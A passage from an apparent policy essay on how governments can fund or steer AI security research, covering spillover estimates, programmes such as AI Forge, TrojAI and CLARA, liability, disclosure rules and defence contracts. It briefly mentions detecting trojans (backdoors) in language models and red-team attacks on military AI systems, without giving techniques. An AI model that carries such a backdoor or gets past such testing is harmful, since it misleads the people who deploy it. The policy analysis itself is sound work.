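extra private spending = 0.43 × (private ÷ public spending) × extra public spending

In an industry with $2 billion of private and $1 billion of public research, an extra $100 million from the government would lead to about $86 million more from companies. The formula can't be extended to an industry like AI, where private spending is far larger than public spending. With $50 billion of private and $100 million of public research, it would predict that an extra $10 million from the government leads to over $2 billion more from companies, which is not credible.

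The study makes it more plausible that companies will follow public money with their own, which is the hope behind AI Forge. But it covers public money that companies themselves spent on research, while AI Forge pays universities. It also doesn't show whether the extra private research addressed the problems the government cared about. A company might respond to a grant for secure military agents by spending more on agents of every kind.

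### Objections to dedicated funding

A shortage of specialists could limit what funding achieves. If only a few hundred people can do a certain kind of research, a new programme may just move them from one employer to another and raise their pay. Moretti and colleagues found that employment in research rose along with spending, so higher pay didn't absorb all the money. But AI companies compete unusually hard for researchers, and training new ones takes years. AI Forge can help by paying students and postdoctoral researchers. However, only US citizens and permanent residents may lead its projects, and national laboratories can't take part, although staff at one of them, Sandia, helped test TrojAI's detectors.

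Research outside the companies may also come too late in a model's development. The argument for having safety researchers work beside model builders applies to universities that can only query finished models. AI Forge partly addresses this problem by promising universities access to leading companies' models and computing power. DARPA has also begun a programme called CLARA to build assurance into systems from the start, by closely combining machine learning with automated reasoning whose steps people can verify. Daigle (2026), in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*, reports that DARPA considers the industry's usual method, adding reasoning tools to a language model, to give only weak assurance. Some work still has to come late, and IARPA concentrated on finished models because organisations often get theirs from someone else and can't inspect the training.

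Speed is a harder problem. TrojAI began with image classifiers in 2020 and held its first contest on large language models in 2024, well over a year after ChatGPT appeared. A defence that takes four years to develop and two more to buy may protect a kind of model no longer in use. AI Forge's one-year projects and twice-yearly revisions should help with the research, but they don't speed up military purchasing.

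### Changing what companies study

Governments can also change companies' incentives and leave the research to them. Liability does this by making a company pay for harm it could have prevented. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in 1,000. It prevents $10 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth the cost. But a company that expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm would leave the safeguard out, because it would save the company only $1 million a year. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would put the safeguard in. Liability therefore suits misuse, where much of the harm falls on people who aren't customers. It works less well for very large disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and for thefts that nobody can trace.

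Disclosure rules would cost less. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, proposes giving the government and the public a clearer view of how companies automate AI research. It also proposes offering companies incentives to move resources to safer activities if that work becomes too dangerous. The proposal isn't about security research, but the same approach could apply to it. Companies could report how many people and how much computing power they devote to research on theft, misuse and attacks on agents, without publishing details that help attackers. Officials could then use these reports to check whether a problem is underfunded before paying for research on it. The reports would be better evidence than agreement among workshop participants.

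Contracts are the most direct tool for military needs. If the Pentagon set aside 5% of a $200 million AI contract for security work, that would provide $10 million, as much as it requested for GARD's final year. The Pentagon could also require the company to let a team like SABER's attack the system, and withhold part of the payment until the system passed. Adoption would be much less of a problem because the military would have already decided to buy the product. But the Orange Book showed that companies may ignore requirements far from what their other customers want, or satisfy them only on paper. The contract dispute with Anthropic showed that a military customer may also use its buying power to remove a safeguard.

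A government also can't use a contract to get a method that nobody has invented. If the Pentagon demanded proof today that a large language model contained no trojan, an honest supplier would have to refuse. The research has to come first, and a company with plenty of civilian customers may give up the contract rather than pay for that research.
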